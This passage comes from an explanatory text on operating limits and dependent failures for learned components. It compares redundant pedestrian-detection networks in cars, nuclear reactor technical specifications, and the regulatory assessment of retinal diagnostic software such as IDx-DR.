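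The infinite worth has little to do with dependence, however. In the tree, sensor 2 can miss an object only if the traffic is dense and the object is distant, so it never misses if either condition is removed. In the network, it still misses between 0.24 and 0.56 per cent of objects in lighter traffic. The dependence that the network adds makes the rate at which both sensors miss only about 6 per cent higher than the product of their separate rates. A tree with an event for ordinary misses, like L₀ in the pedestrian tree, would also have given a finite worth. An analyst who finds an infinite worth for an environmental condition should check whether the tree lacks such an event.

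The tables also show why a developer cannot assess limits one at a time. Allowing only light traffic divides the probability by 4.64, and allowing only nearby objects divides it by 2.31. If the effects multiplied, the two limits together would leave about 17 misses per million. The tables give 43, slightly more than the 40 that remain with the traffic limit alone. This is because sensor 2 misses fewer distant objects than near ones in light traffic. That pattern may be an accident of the invented data, but real detectors can have similar interactions, so the developer has to recalculate for each combination of limits.

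#### Excluding a condition and changing it

Gansch and colleagues warn that measures of this kind can mislead when conditions influence one another. In their hypothetical example, a camera-based detector misses 5.5 per cent of objects overall but, their tables imply, only 4.8 per cent in bright light. The lower rate is due to the sunny weather that accompanies bright light, rather than to the brightness itself. Brightening every image raises the miss rate to 5.66 per cent, while shifting the images towards medium brightness lowers it to 5.39 per cent.

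They therefore recommend calculating what happens when someone changes a condition and leaves its causes alone. This is the right calculation for a change to the car, but not for an operating limit, which selects encounters without altering them. If the car drove itself only in bright light, it really would miss 4.8 per cent, because most of the remaining encounters would be sunny.

But that benefit depends on the local weather. On a bright day with snow, the same tables give a miss rate of 10.5 per cent, so a limit on brightness would work badly at a ski resort. A limit on snow would be more reliable there, but the developer needs to understand the causes to see that.

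#### Rain, brakes and weak influences

Dependence can also link perception to another part of the car. In an example from Werling and colleagues, rain shortens the distance at which the car detects an obstacle and lengthens the braking distance by making the road slippery. Suppose, with invented figures, that the car detects a pedestrian at 60 metres in dry weather and at 35 metres in rain, and needs 30 metres to stop on a dry road and 40 on a wet one. If it rains in 5 per cent of encounters, the car fails to stop in time in 5 per cent of encounters. An analyst who treated late detection and a slippery road as independent would multiply 0.05 by 0.05 and expect failure in only 0.25 per cent.

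Slippery roads can also make a backup fail. Werling and colleagues describe a car that is supposed to stop when its steering control fails. If ice caused the failure, the brakes will not work well either.

Their procedure starts with the factor screening described earlier, which normally drops conditions with little effect. They make an exception for a weak factor that affects several redundant channels, because it might still matter for the combined risk. For example, a factor that is present in half of all encounters might raise both networks' miss rates by 50 per cent when present and lower them by 50 per cent when absent. Double misses would rise by a quarter, but each network's average miss rate would stay the same, so an engineer who tested the networks separately could dismiss every such factor. If ten of them occurred independently and their effects multiplied, double misses would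 rise more than ninefold, from 2 to about 19 per million.

#### Factors that nobody has named

A Bayesian network contains only the factors someone put into it. If nobody thinks of the trolleys, it will give 2 double misses per million, just as the simple multiplication does.

An experiment by Gottschalk and colleagues gives some idea of how much dependence can remain. The two networks had different training data, architectures and starting weights. The experiment sorted test images into eight equal groups by how uncertain the networks were about them. If the networks' errors were related only through the difficulty of the images, and uncertainty captured that difficulty, the errors should have been nearly independent within each group. The correlation was lowest in the most uncertain group, but even there it was 0.27 for handwritten letters and 0.23 for photographs. Uncertainty is only a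 rough measure of difficulty, and grouping by a list of real conditions might leave less dependence or more.

Werling and colleagues offer a partial remedy. They fit formulas to measurements such as detection distance, then examine the residuals, which are the differences between a formula's predictions and the results. If two residuals tend to be large in the same test runs, an unidentified factor links them. The engineers can add this link to the model with a copula, a function that joins separate distributions into a combined one. The widely used Gaussian copula requires only one correlation for each pair of variables.

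Detection distances are more informative than misses because every test run provides a pair of them, one from each network. Suppose a network misses a pedestrian when it detects them too late for the car to stop, and a Gaussian copula describes the dependence between the two networks' detection distances. A correlation of about 0.17 would then raise double misses from 2 to 10 per million and use up the budget. A thousand test runs would be enough to estimate such a correlation with useful precision, to within about 0.06.

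The calculation is weakest where it extrapolates from ordinary distances to rare misses. In those thousand runs, the camera network would miss about one pedestrian and the lidar network about two, so nearly all the evidence comes from successful detections. A Gaussian copula also links extreme values much less closely than ordinary ones. A trolley that makes both networks fail but hardly ever appears would barely change the measured correlation.

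### Testing both networks together

In a joint test, the developer runs both networks on the same encounters and counts the pedestrians that both miss. This count includes the effect of the unnamed factors, provided that the test has the same mix of encounters as the road. By the 3/n rule, showing that the double-miss rate is below 10 per million requires about 300,000 encounters without a double miss.

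Even a good pair of networks could easily fail this test. If the misses really are independent, the true rate is 2 per million, and there is a 45 per cent chance of at least one double miss in 300,000 encounters. Allowing for a few double misses makes the test fairer but longer:

| Double misses allowed | Encounters needed | Chance that an independent pair passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 55% |
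| 1 | 474,000 | 75% |
| 2 | 630,000 | 87% |

If the developer could assume that the networks' misses were independent, separate tests would be much shorter. Each network would need a miss rate below 0.32 per cent, since 0.0032 squared is about 10 per million. Because both claims must hold, Gottschalk and colleagues divide the permitted 5 per cent chance of error between the two claims. Each network then needs about 1,200 encounters without a miss. A developer who does not know whether the misses are independent therefore needs about 130 times as much test data.

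#### Looking only at the camera's misses

Most of the 300,000 encounters provide no information about overlap, because the camera network detects the pedestrian. The developer could instead collect only the camera network's misses and check whether the lidar network missed the same people. About 370 camera misses with no lidar miss among them would show that β is below 0.8 per cent. But the camera network misses only one pedestrian in 1,000, so unless the developer has a quicker way to find misses, collecting 370 would take about 370,000 ordinary encounters, more than the original 300,000.

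The developer needs a reference that depends on neither network, such as careful human labelling or, on a test track, pedestrians who carry position transmitters. A quicker method is to look for pedestrians that the lidar network reported and the camera network did not, but the estimated β will then be zero however much the networks' misses overlap, because the lidar network has by definition detected every one of these pedestrians.

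Staging the encounters creates a different bias. People in dark coats on an unlit track would cause many camera misses, but the lidar network would detect most of them because it does not depend on visible light. The resulting β would be low, but it would not apply to trolleys. The staged misses have to resemble the camera network's misses on the road, and the developer can learn what those are only by collecting some of them.

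#### When a joint test is affordable

For the pedestrian example, the cost is manageable. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that labelling one image costs about €0.78 to €22.50 at 2019 German wages. Labelling one image for each of 300,000 encounters would cost roughly €230,000 to €6.8 million. A real test would need several images per encounter, and driving to collect them.

Stricter targets quickly become impossible to demonstrate. Gottschalk and colleagues also estimate how many labelled images it would take to show that a perception system causes far fewer deaths than drivers in Germany, where there were 4 traffic deaths per billion kilometres in 2019. Under their most favourable assumptions, a direct test needs 1.5 trillion images. Two independent subsystems would reduce this to 52 million, but a correlation of only 0.01 between their errors would raise it to 37 billion. In BMW's example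 of a partly blocked lane, demonstrating the permitted failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷ would require 6 million encounters without a failure. At one encounter every 50 hours, that would take 300 million hours of driving.

A developer with such a target has to combine the methods. Joint tests can show that double misses are rare under the conditions that matter most, and a model can extend the result to the whole system. Similarly, when Werling and colleagues identify a distinct common cause, they split the test data by that cause and estimate the failure probabilities separately for each part.

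If a developer uses the double misses from a joint test to draw the operating limit, the same test cannot show how low the rate is within that limit. Suppose three double misses occur in 300,000 encounters, all in drizzle, and excluding drizzle leaves 280,000 encounters without any. The 3/n rule would put the rate in the smaller domain below 11 per million, but the rule applies only if the developer chose the domain before seeing the results. Any set of failures has something in common if one looks long enough, so it is always possible to draw a limit that excludes them all. The three misses are a good reason to suspect drizzle, but the developer needs new encounters, all in the smaller domain, to show that excluding it was enough.

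## Operating limits in nuclear licences

Nuclear regulators were setting operating limits decades before anyone needed them for neural networks. Each US power reactor runs under technical specifications, which are limits and duties that form part of its operating licence. The licence applicant derives them from its analysis of possible accidents, proposes them, and explains its reasons in a separate, non-binding statement. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can add others.

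Fault trees have a smaller role here than in the pedestrian example. Limits on pressures and temperatures come mainly from calculations that do not use failure probabilities. Fault trees help decide which equipment must work and how long it may be out of service.

### What a licence limits

The federal regulation 10 CFR 50.36 prescribes the contents of the specifications. Its current text, in eCFR's *§ 50.36 Technical specifications*, has four categories that matter most for operation:

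- **Safety limits** apply to important physical variables, such as pressure, and protect the barriers that hold back radioactivity. If a reactor exceeds one, the operator must shut it down and may not restart it until the NRC agrees.
- **Limiting safety system settings** are the values at which automatic protection acts. Where a variable has a safety limit, the protection must correct the problem before the variable exceeds that limit.
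- **Limiting conditions for operation** state the lowest performance of equipment that safe operation requires. If the plant doesn't meet one, the operator must shut down the reactor or follow a remedy that the specifications permit, such as a repair within a set time.
- **Surveillance requirements** are the tests, calibrations and inspections that show whether the equipment still works and the plant is within its limits.

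The specifications also cover administrative controls and design features, such as materials and geometry, whose alteration would significantly affect safety.

### Following the pressure in a reactor

In an example from the NRC, the safety analysis uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure), or about 91 bar, and the licence then sets the same limit. In boiling water reactors, this figure comes from the strength of the pressure vessel, which has a design pressure of 1,250 psig. The engineering code for such vessels allows the pressure to exceed this briefly by 10 per cent, up to 1,375 psig. The instruments measure the steam pressure at the top of the vessel, but the weight of the water makes the pressure higher at the bottom, so engineers allow only 1,325 psig at the top.

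Engineers next choose the pressure at which the reactor automatically shuts down. The remaining figures are illustrative. Suppose the valves in the steam lines suddenly close. The pressure rises, and it keeps rising briefly after the shutdown signal because the control rods take time to move. The engineers calculate the peak pressure in the worst such event, using pessimistic assumptions about the equipment. They find that a signal at a true pressure of 1,080 psig keeps the peak at 1,300 psig, below the safety limit.

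But the instrument may read too low. If its calibration can be wrong by 16 psi and its reading can drift by another 12 before the next calibration, engineers who treat the two errors as independent combine them as

√(16² + 12²) = 20 psi

and set the shutdown signal no higher than 1,060 psig. If a hot instrument room could cause both errors at once, they would have to add them instead. The allowance would be 28 psi and the highest setting 1,052. Independence therefore matters even in this calculation, although an error in judging it costs only 8 psi.

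The analysis also assumes a starting pressure. A limiting condition requires the pressure to stay at or below that value, for example 1,020 psig, during normal operation. If the pressure goes higher, the operators might have 15 minutes to bring it back within the limit and, if they fail, 12 hours to shut down the reactor. A surveillance requirement obliges them to check the pressure every 12 hours.

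The analysis assumes that the steam valves close and checks whether the vessel survives. None of these steps uses the probability that the valves close. This approach is called deterministic. It protects against the unknown through pessimistic assumptions and the margins between the numbers.

### Which equipment needs a limit

The automatic shutdown protects the vessel only if the equipment behind it works. The regulation requires a limiting condition for anything that meets at least one of four criteria:

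1. It is an instrument used to detect serious deterioration of the coolant system's boundary and indicate it in the control room.
2. It is a variable, design feature or restriction that the accident analysis takes as a starting condition, such as the 1,020 psig above.
3. It is equipment that the analysis relies on to limit an accident.
4. It is equipment that operating experience or a probabilistic risk assessment has shown to be significant to public health and safety.

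The second and third criteria apply to accidents that threaten one of the barriers around the radioactive material.

A probabilistic risk assessment starts with events that disturb the plant, such as a loss of power from the grid, and follows the combinations of later successes and failures that could damage the reactor core. Fault trees give the probability that each safety system fails. The core damage frequency is the sum of the probabilities of the resulting cut sets, each multiplied by the frequency of the event that starts it.

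Under the fourth criterion, these calculations can add equipment to the list but cannot remove equipment that meets one of the other three criteria. A pump that the accident analysis relies on needs a limiting condition even if the risk assessment shows that its failure adds little risk.

Many equipment limits also come from an older rule, the single failure criterion, under which a safety function must survive the failure of any one component. The NRC says its standard specifications preserve this criterion, largely by requiring all redundant components of safety systems to be operable. In a fault tree, the criterion means that no single component failure may be a minimal cut set for the loss of the function. If a plant has two emergency generators, A and B, and needs only one, the minimal cut set is {A, B}. When technicians take A apart for maintenance, the set shrinks to {B}, and the plant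 no longer meets the criterion. The specifications allow this for a limited period, called the completion time.

### How long a generator may be out of service

A risk assessment can help set that period. Suppose a long loss of grid power happens once in 100 years, each generator fails to run with probability 0.01, and the core suffers damage if both fail. If their failures are independent, this cut set contributes

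0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 × 10⁻⁶ per year

to the core damage frequency. With A out of service, only B stands between the loss of power and core damage, and the contribution is 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 × 10⁻⁴ per year. The outage has raised it by about 1 × 10⁻⁴.

If one outage may add at most 1 × 10⁻⁶ to the probability of core damage, then

allowed time = (1 × 10⁻⁶) / (1 × 10⁻⁴ per year) = 0.01 years

or about 3.7 days. A full assessment includes many more cut sets. It also considers large early releases of radioactivity, which can make the allowed time shorter.

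If 5 per cent of each generator's failures have a common cause that also disables the other, the contribution with both generators available rises from 1 to about 5.9 per million years. The allowed time for planned maintenance also rises, to 3.9 days, because the second generator provides less protection and removing it therefore adds less risk.

If A is out because it failed, however, B may have the same fault, and B's probability of failing is 5.9 per cent instead of 1 per cent. The allowed time then falls to about 15 hours. This is a good reason to check the working generator promptly, and NRC's standard specifications include such a check. Similarly, a miss by the car's camera network is a warning that its lidar network may have the same fault.

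Limiting each outage also does not limit the yearly total. Twelve outages of 3.7 days would each meet the limit, but together they would add 12 per million to the year's probability of core damage, twelve times the original contribution from independent failures. The average therefore needs a limit too, as with the budget for missed pedestrians.

The NRC's guide for this kind of calculation is Regulatory Guide 1.177. Its second revision, which the NRC announced in *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2021), covers changes to completion times and test intervals. In it, the NRC asks licensees to consider engineering issues as well as the risk figures.

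### Completion times that change with the plant

A fixed completion time does not depend on what else is broken. Under a risk-informed completion time programme, the operator can extend the fixed time by calculating a new one for the plant's actual state. The NRC has approved such programmes for plants with a good enough risk assessment.

Under the industry's guidance for them, NEI 06-09, the added core damage probability may reach 1 × 10⁻⁵, ten times the figure above, but the operator should take measures against the extra risk before the total gets that high. If generator A is out for planned maintenance and failures are independent, the calculated limit is about 37 days, but the guidance also sets a fixed maximum of 30 days, so A must be back in service by then.

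Suppose a line to the grid goes out of service after 10 days, which makes a long loss of power five times as likely. The first 10 days have used 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ of the allowance, and the remaining 7.3 × 10⁻⁶ will now last just over 5 days. The operator has to finish the repair about two weeks earlier than planned or restore the line.

The upper limit matters most for equipment that appears unimportant. If an outage raised the core damage frequency by 1 × 10⁻⁷ per year, the formula alone would allow it to last 100 years, and the plant would in effect have a different design from the one the NRC licensed. The risk assessment may also have left out the event that the equipment is needed for. A fixed limit restricts how long the plant relies on that calculation alone. Similarly, if a car continues in a smaller domain after a sensor fails, its developer could require a repair within a set number of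 days, however low the calculated risk.

### Proposals to give risk calculations more weight

Three US industry groups have petitioned the NRC to allow risk assessment to be used to remove limits as well as add them. The NRC docketed the petition in October 2024, and it appears in the Federal Register's *Technical Specifications for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2024). Under the proposal, an item that meets the second or third criterion would need a limiting condition only if a probabilistic risk assessment also showed it to be significant to public health and safety. The groups argue that this would allow improvements in safety and operation that the present rule prevents.

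This argument has some merit, since a limit on unimportant equipment can force a shutdown that has risks of its own. But the change would make omissions in the fault tree more dangerous. If an analyst overlooks a flood that would disable every pump except one, that pump will look unimportant in the tree. Under the petition, the pump could then lose its limit, which it now keeps if the accident analysis relies on it.

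The petitioners also want to delete limiting safety system settings as a separate category. The standard specifications have already merged these settings with the limiting conditions for instruments, and the petitioners report that the industry and the NRC have disagreed about which settings belong in the category. The NRC still listed the petition as open in October 2025.

Part 53, a separate NRC rule for commercial plants, divides the equipment differently. eCFR's *§ 53.710 Maintaining capabilities and availability of structures, systems, and components* requires limiting conditions in the technical specifications for safety-related equipment, which the plant needs in the accidents it was designed for. For other equipment that is significant for safety, it instead requires control measures that establish how the licensee will keep the equipment available and who may change the plant's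 configuration.

In mid-2026 the NRC proposed a much wider revision, which Patel (2026) calls possibly the most consequential in a generation in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. Licensees can already make some changes to a plant without prior approval, as long as the changes make accidents and equipment malfunctions no more than minimally more likely. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would let them show this with quantitative risk results. The accompanying draft guidance would set thresholds for sorting events into those the plant's design must handle and those beyond it. Probability could then help determine which accidents engineers analyse, and so affect even the deterministic limits.

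### Canada and the IAEA

Canada's equivalent of the technical specifications is the safe operating envelope, the set of limits and conditions within which a station must operate to comply with the safety analysis behind its licence. Under the Canadian definition, the operator must also be able to monitor and control these limits and conditions. A car's operator can monitor rain but cannot control it, and can only decide whether the car drives in it.

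The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses the term "operational limits and conditions" for much the same system. Its guidance covers safety limits, safety system settings, limits for normal operation, surveillance, and the actions to take when the plant departs from a limit. The IAEA also recommends leaving enough distance between normal operation and the safety system settings to avoid frequent automatic shutdowns. A rain monitor that stops the car in every shower is likewise set too close to normal operation.

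### Reactor limits and limits for learned components

Four questions help to compare operating limits in different fields:

| Question | Power reactor | Car with learned components |
|---|---|---|
| Which variables bound operation? | Physical variables such as pressure, and the availability of named equipment | Conditions around the car, such as rain, light and type of road, and its speed |
| Where does the number come from? | Accident analysis with margins; partly fault trees for equipment and repair times | Measured miss rates combined in a fault tree, or expert judgement |
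| What happens when the system crosses the limit? | Automatic protection, repair within a set time, or shutdown | A handover to a person or an attempt to stop safely |
| How may the limit be changed? | The NRC approves an amendment to the licence | The manufacturer declares a new domain for approval, or the authority amends its rule |

The reactor has several limits on the same variable, and crossing the first still leaves a large margin before an accident. Developers can set limits in the same way. Suppose tests support driving in rain of up to 7.7 millimetres per hour, the rain sensor can read 1.2 millimetres per hour too low, and the rain can strengthen by 2.5 millimetres per hour during the 45 seconds it takes to hand control to the driver. The car should then begin the handover when the sensor reads 7.7 − 1.2 − 2.5 = 4 millimetres per hour.

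The rules for returning to operation are also stricter for a reactor than for a car. After a reactor exceeds a safety limit, the licensee must find the cause, record what it did to prevent a repetition, and get the NRC's permission before restarting, even if the pressure is back within the limit. A car normally resumes when the rain stops. That is reasonable if the monitor detected the rain in time, but if the records include a drive through heavy rain that the monitor missed, the allowance for missed rain may be wrong for every car of that model. Investigating before the fleet drives in rain again would be closer to nuclear practice.

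A learned component also makes it harder to keep a limit up to date. A reactor keeps the same pressure vessel for decades, but a developer may retrain a network several times a year, which can invalidate the miss rates on which a rain limit is based. Nuclear specifications deal with such changes by listing the design features that would significantly affect safety if altered. The equivalent for a car would be to approve the rain limit only for a particular set of network weights.

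### Why a pressure is easier to limit than an image

The more serious difference is in how much engineers can infer about values they have not tested. A vessel that withstands 1,375 psig also withstands 1,200 at the same temperature, because the stress in its wall rises with the pressure. One test near the top of the range therefore gives engineers strong evidence about every lower pressure. A pedestrian detector that passes a test in heavy rain may still fail in drizzle, because the scene may differ in other ways, such as the pedestrian pushing a large object.

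Pressure and temperature also describe most of what matters for the vessel wall, but rainfall only roughly summarises what reaches the network.

Some changes in a reactor are abrupt. If a fuel rod gives off too much heat, a film of steam can cover its surface, and its temperature then jumps by hundreds of degrees. Engineers use formulas fitted to laboratory measurements to predict when this will happen. Reactor limits therefore already depend on something rather like a small learned component. Engineers apply each formula only within the range of conditions covered by the measurements, and add a margin for its errors.

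Such a formula has only a few inputs. Six inputs with ten test values each give a million combinations, and engineers need to test only a small share of them because the formula is smooth. An image can consist of almost 200,000 numbers, and nobody has a physical law for predicting how a detector will perform on untested images. Testing a detector therefore gives a miss rate rather than a boundary below which every input is safe.

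### Learned components in a nuclear plant

In September 2024 the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation and the NRC jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which offers principles rather than requirements. The regulators want developers to start from established safety engineering and to consider the consequences of a failure and how much the system does without human involvement. They also draw attention to the people who work with the system and to managing it throughout its life.

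The existing US regulation would already be difficult to apply to some uses of machine learning. Suppose a plant relied on a network to find coolant leaks in camera images and report them in the control room. If the leaks were serious enough, the network would meet the first criterion and need a limiting condition. The licensee would have to state the lowest acceptable performance, perhaps that the network misses no more than 1 per cent of such leaks. By the 3/n rule, the network would have to detect about 300 leaks without a miss to support that limit. No plant has that many, so most of the evidence would have to come from staged or simulated leaks, which may not look like real ones.

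Surveillance would also be difficult. A network does not wear out, so showing it the same 300 images every three months would reveal only hardware faults or software changes, not changes in lighting or new pipes blocking the view. A useful test would need new images from the current plant, including leaks confirmed by other means.

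## Conditions of use in medical device approval

A medical device is used in thousands of clinics, with different patients and users in each, whereas a reactor's technical specifications apply to one machine in one place. Medical device regulators therefore mainly limit what a device is for, who may use it and on whom. Only a small part of the limits concerns surrounding conditions such as temperature.

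IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, shows how conditions of use apply to a learned component. It checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the blood vessels at the back of the eye and can cause blindness without timely treatment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the system in April 2018. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that it was the first system in any field of medicine to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. IDx, which makes the system, paid for the trial.

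### Six kinds of limit

Innolitics' *IDx-DR* (2018) reproduces the FDA's decision summary, which contains most of the system's limits:

| Kind of limit | What it specifies | For IDx-DR |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | The device's general purpose | Screening for diabetic retinopathy |
| Indications for use | The condition and the patients | Adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy |
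| Contraindications | Cases in which the risk clearly outweighs any benefit | Those of the camera, such as hypersensitivity to light |
| User qualifications | Who may order and operate the device | Health care providers, with training but no experience in eye imaging |
| Compatible equipment | What the device may be connected to | One camera model, the Topcon NW400 |
| Environmental conditions | The surroundings in which the hardware works | The camera's permitted temperature, humidity and air pressure |

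Only the last row concerns the environment in the ordinary sense. IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for medical electrical equipment, requires manufacturers to state the permitted environmental conditions. A companion standard normally requires home-use equipment to work between 5 and 40 degrees Celsius and at 15 to 90 per cent humidity. These ranges protect the electronics but do not cover room brightness, which can spoil a photograph.

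For a learned component, however, the patient, the operator and the camera also determine the input. A cataract, which clouds the lens of the eye, affects a retinal photograph much as fog affects a road scene. In the IDx-DR trial, 48 per cent of the participants without a usable result had lenses that were clouded or could not be graded, compared with 10 per cent of the others. An indication that restricts the patient group can therefore serve the same purpose as a weather limit for a car.

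A manufacturer may market a device only for its authorised uses, but US law generally lets doctors use it on other patients if they judge that appropriate. A photograph does not show whether a patient has had an earlier diagnosis, so the clinic's staff have to check that limit themselves.

### From a hazard to harm

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A sequence of events first leads to a hazardous situation, in which someone is exposed to a hazard, and the hazardous situation may then lead to harm. The standard's explanatory annex calls the probabilities of these two steps P1 and P2, so

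probability of harm = P1 × P2

P2 is the probability of harm once the hazardous situation exists, so multiplying the two does not assume independence.

For IDx-DR, one hazardous situation is that a patient with retinopathy receives a negative result. This happened to 25 of the 819 patients with usable results, so the probability of the situation (P1) is about 0.03. If one in fifty such patients loses some sight because of the delay, which is an invented figure, the probability that the situation leads to harm (P2) is 0.02, and the overall probability of harm is about 6 in 10,000 patients screened. Better photographs lower P1, and testing the patient again a year later lowers P2 because the clinic has another chance to find the disease before it does damage.

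Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer sets and must justify its own criteria for acceptable risk, because the standard does not include a risk budget. The manufacturer also chooses how to analyse the sequence of events. The accompanying guidance, ISO/TR 24971, describes fault tree analysis as one of several techniques, and a manufacturer can comply without drawing a tree. The FDA's rule for retinal software, in eCFR's *Diagnostic Devices*, likewise does not name a method for the "comprehensive hazard analysis" it requires.

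Estimating P1 for software is difficult because, as discussed earlier, a design error has no failure rate in the usual sense. IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, avoids this problem. Manufacturers classifying software by risk must assume that it will fail, then consider what harm protective measures outside the software would prevent. That assumption makes sense for ordinary programs with unknown errors, but a clinical trial can measure how often a learned component misses a disease.

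### A fault tree for a hospital's imaging software

Hospitals can also use fault trees to decide what checks a learned component needs. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2022) adapts a method from radiation oncology. Its example is a generic process in which a model is used to detect tumours in scans and physicians use its output to choose a treatment.

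They first map the process and list how each step could fail. Each failure receives a score from 1 to 10 for how often it occurs, how severe it is and how hard it is to detect. The product of the three scores is its priority:

| Cause of a faulty model output | Occurrence | Severity | Difficulty of detection | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Improper input | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
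| Model not robust | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |

The scores are illustrative. The last row has the highest priority because a model sensitive to small changes in a scan can give a wrong answer that looks normal.

Mercolli and colleagues then draw a fault tree for a patient who receives the wrong treatment. The branches that involve the model are:

```
The patient receives the wrong treatment
└─ OR
   ├─ the physicians prescribe the wrong treatment
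   │  └─ AND
   │     ├─ the model's output is wrong
   │     │  └─ OR
   │     │     ├─ the input is faulty
   │     │     └─ the model fails
   │     └─ the physicians do not notice the error
   └─ the staff administer the treatment wrongly
```

Because of the AND gate, the hospital could in principle put all its effort into helping physicians notice errors. This would lower the difficulty of detection from 10, which would also lower the priority. Mercolli and colleagues add that this would leave only one barrier between a wrong output and the patient. They recommend further measures, such as regularly testing the model on the hospital's own images, including deliberately corrupted ones.

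Physician review protects patients less if physicians and the model make the same mistakes. Suppose the model misses 5 per cent of tumours, and physicians reading the scans without the model would miss 10 per cent. If these errors were independent, the AND gate in the fault tree would correctly give 0.5 per cent as the share of tumours that both miss. But faint tumours are hard for both to detect, and a physician may search less carefully after the model has found nothing. If physicians miss 40 per cent of the tumours that the model missed, the share that both miss is 2 per cent, four times as high.

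The priority numbers cannot show this, because they are not probabilities. An occurrence score of 1 means a frequency below 0.01 per cent and a score of 10 means one above 5 per cent, so a score ten times higher means a frequency at least 500 times higher. Mercolli and colleagues themselves question whether multiplying the scores is meaningful, and warn that the scores are subjective. The method is useful for deciding where to look first, but a hospital could not use it to calculate an operating limit.

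### How the FDA assessed IDx-DR

No physician checks IDx-DR's results, so its fault tree has no AND gate requiring a physician to miss the disease as well. If the software misses the disease, the patient receives a negative result, which makes the software's miss a minimal cut set by itself. The approval therefore relied heavily on a trial of the whole system, including the camera and its operators.

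An operator takes two photographs of each eye. One algorithm checks their focus, colour, exposure and field of view within seconds, and the diagnostic algorithm assesses them only if they are good enough. The diagnostic algorithm has separate detectors for different signs of disease, such as small bleeds and fatty deposits, and combines their outputs. Abràmoff and colleagues describe the detectors as partially dependent. They all use the same photographs, so a blurred one could impair them all. The quality check protects against this shared cause of failure.

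After three failed attempts, the operator widens the patient's pupils with eye drops and can try three more times. If these attempts also fail, the system reports insufficient quality. In the trial, 65 per cent of patients needed only one attempt and 24 per cent needed the drops. The system gave no diagnosis for 33 of the 852 patients with a reference diagnosis, or about 4 per cent.

The trial enrolled 900 people at ten US primary care practices in 2017. None of the operators had photographed eyes before, and each received four hours of training. Certified photographers then took more detailed images with another camera, and three expert readers graded them to provide the reference diagnosis. The results for the 819 patients who could be fully analysed were:

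| | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 173 | 65 |
| Negative result | 25 | 556 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the system detects, 173 of 198, or 87.4 per cent. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease who receive a negative result, 556 of 621, or 89.5 per cent. ("Disease" here means more than mild retinopathy, or swelling in the centre of the retina.)

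The targets were 85 per cent for sensitivity and 82.5 per cent for specificity. The measured sensitivity was above its target, but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 81.8 to 91.2 per cent, so the trial did not establish that the true value exceeds 85 per cent. The formal test only had to rule out a sensitivity of 75 per cent or less, which it did. An almost identical system had reached a sensitivity of 97 per cent in the laboratory. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the trial's stricter reference diagnosis and to photographs taken by newly trained staff.

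The detection rate also depends on what happens to patients without a result. Ten of the 33 had the disease. If all 33 went to a specialist who diagnosed them correctly, screening would find 183 of 208 diseased patients, or 88 per cent. If none of them went, it would find only 83 per cent, which is below the target. The label therefore instructs clinics to retest such patients immediately or refer them.

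Some figures depend on the mix of patients, just as the miss rate of a car's camera depends on the mix of day and night driving. In the trial, 73 per cent of patients with a positive result had the disease. The organisers had recruited people with poorly controlled diabetes to obtain enough cases, and about 24 per cent of the analysed patients had the disease. In a clinic where 5 per cent of patients have the disease, the same sensitivity and specificity would make only 30 per cent of positive results correct.

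An average can also hide poor performance in one group. Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of race on sensitivity, but only 12 of the 819 patients were Asian. At the study's average rate of disease, about three of those 12 would have had it, far too few to show whether the system works equally well for Asian patients.

#### Requirements for later devices

The FDA used its De Novo route, which is for new types of device with low or moderate risk. The decision created a category, retinal diagnostic software, and requirements called special controls, which also apply to later devices of the same type. Manufacturers must provide a hazard analysis, clinical tests under the expected conditions of use, operator training and a study of how the camera and the user affect the results. The label must state how well the device performed and on which patients.

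Under one of these controls, the manufacturer must justify treating several samples from the same patient as independent. The 819 patients supplied at least 3,276 photographs, but the photographs count as 819 trials, just as many video images of one pedestrian count as one encounter.

In a smaller study, operators photographed 24 people ten times each, using two cameras of the same model, and the system gave the same result every time for 23 of them. This is good evidence that the operator and the individual camera matter little. It also suggests that the system would often miss the same patient again on the same day, so an immediate second test would find few of the 25 missed cases. The FDA relies instead on later screenings, since the disease progresses slowly. That is more reasonable, because although the disease counted as present from level 35 on the grading scale, the system detected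 every trial participant whose retinopathy had reached the more advanced level 43.

### Rejected photographs in Thailand

A quality check can make a system safer but harder to use. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020), researchers observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that were using a retinal system developed by Google. The system rejected photographs below a certain quality. These made up more than a fifth of the total, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* in MIT Technology Review. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor lighting. Poor lighting can mean too much light for retinal photographs, because pupils narrow in a bright room and the camera then captures less of the retina.

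Patients whose photographs failed the check had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day. Some nurses believed that the rejected photographs showed healthy eyes and spent time retaking or editing them. The limit probably worked as intended, since a blurred photograph can hide signs of disease, but the extra visit was hard for patients who had to miss work or had no car.

Rejections were also common in the IDx-DR trial, where 35 per cent of patients needed more than one attempt. That figure counts patients, each of whom needed four good photographs, so it is not directly comparable with the Thai figure, which is a share of photographs. But the American operators could make up to six attempts and use eye drops, and only 4 per cent of patients had no result.

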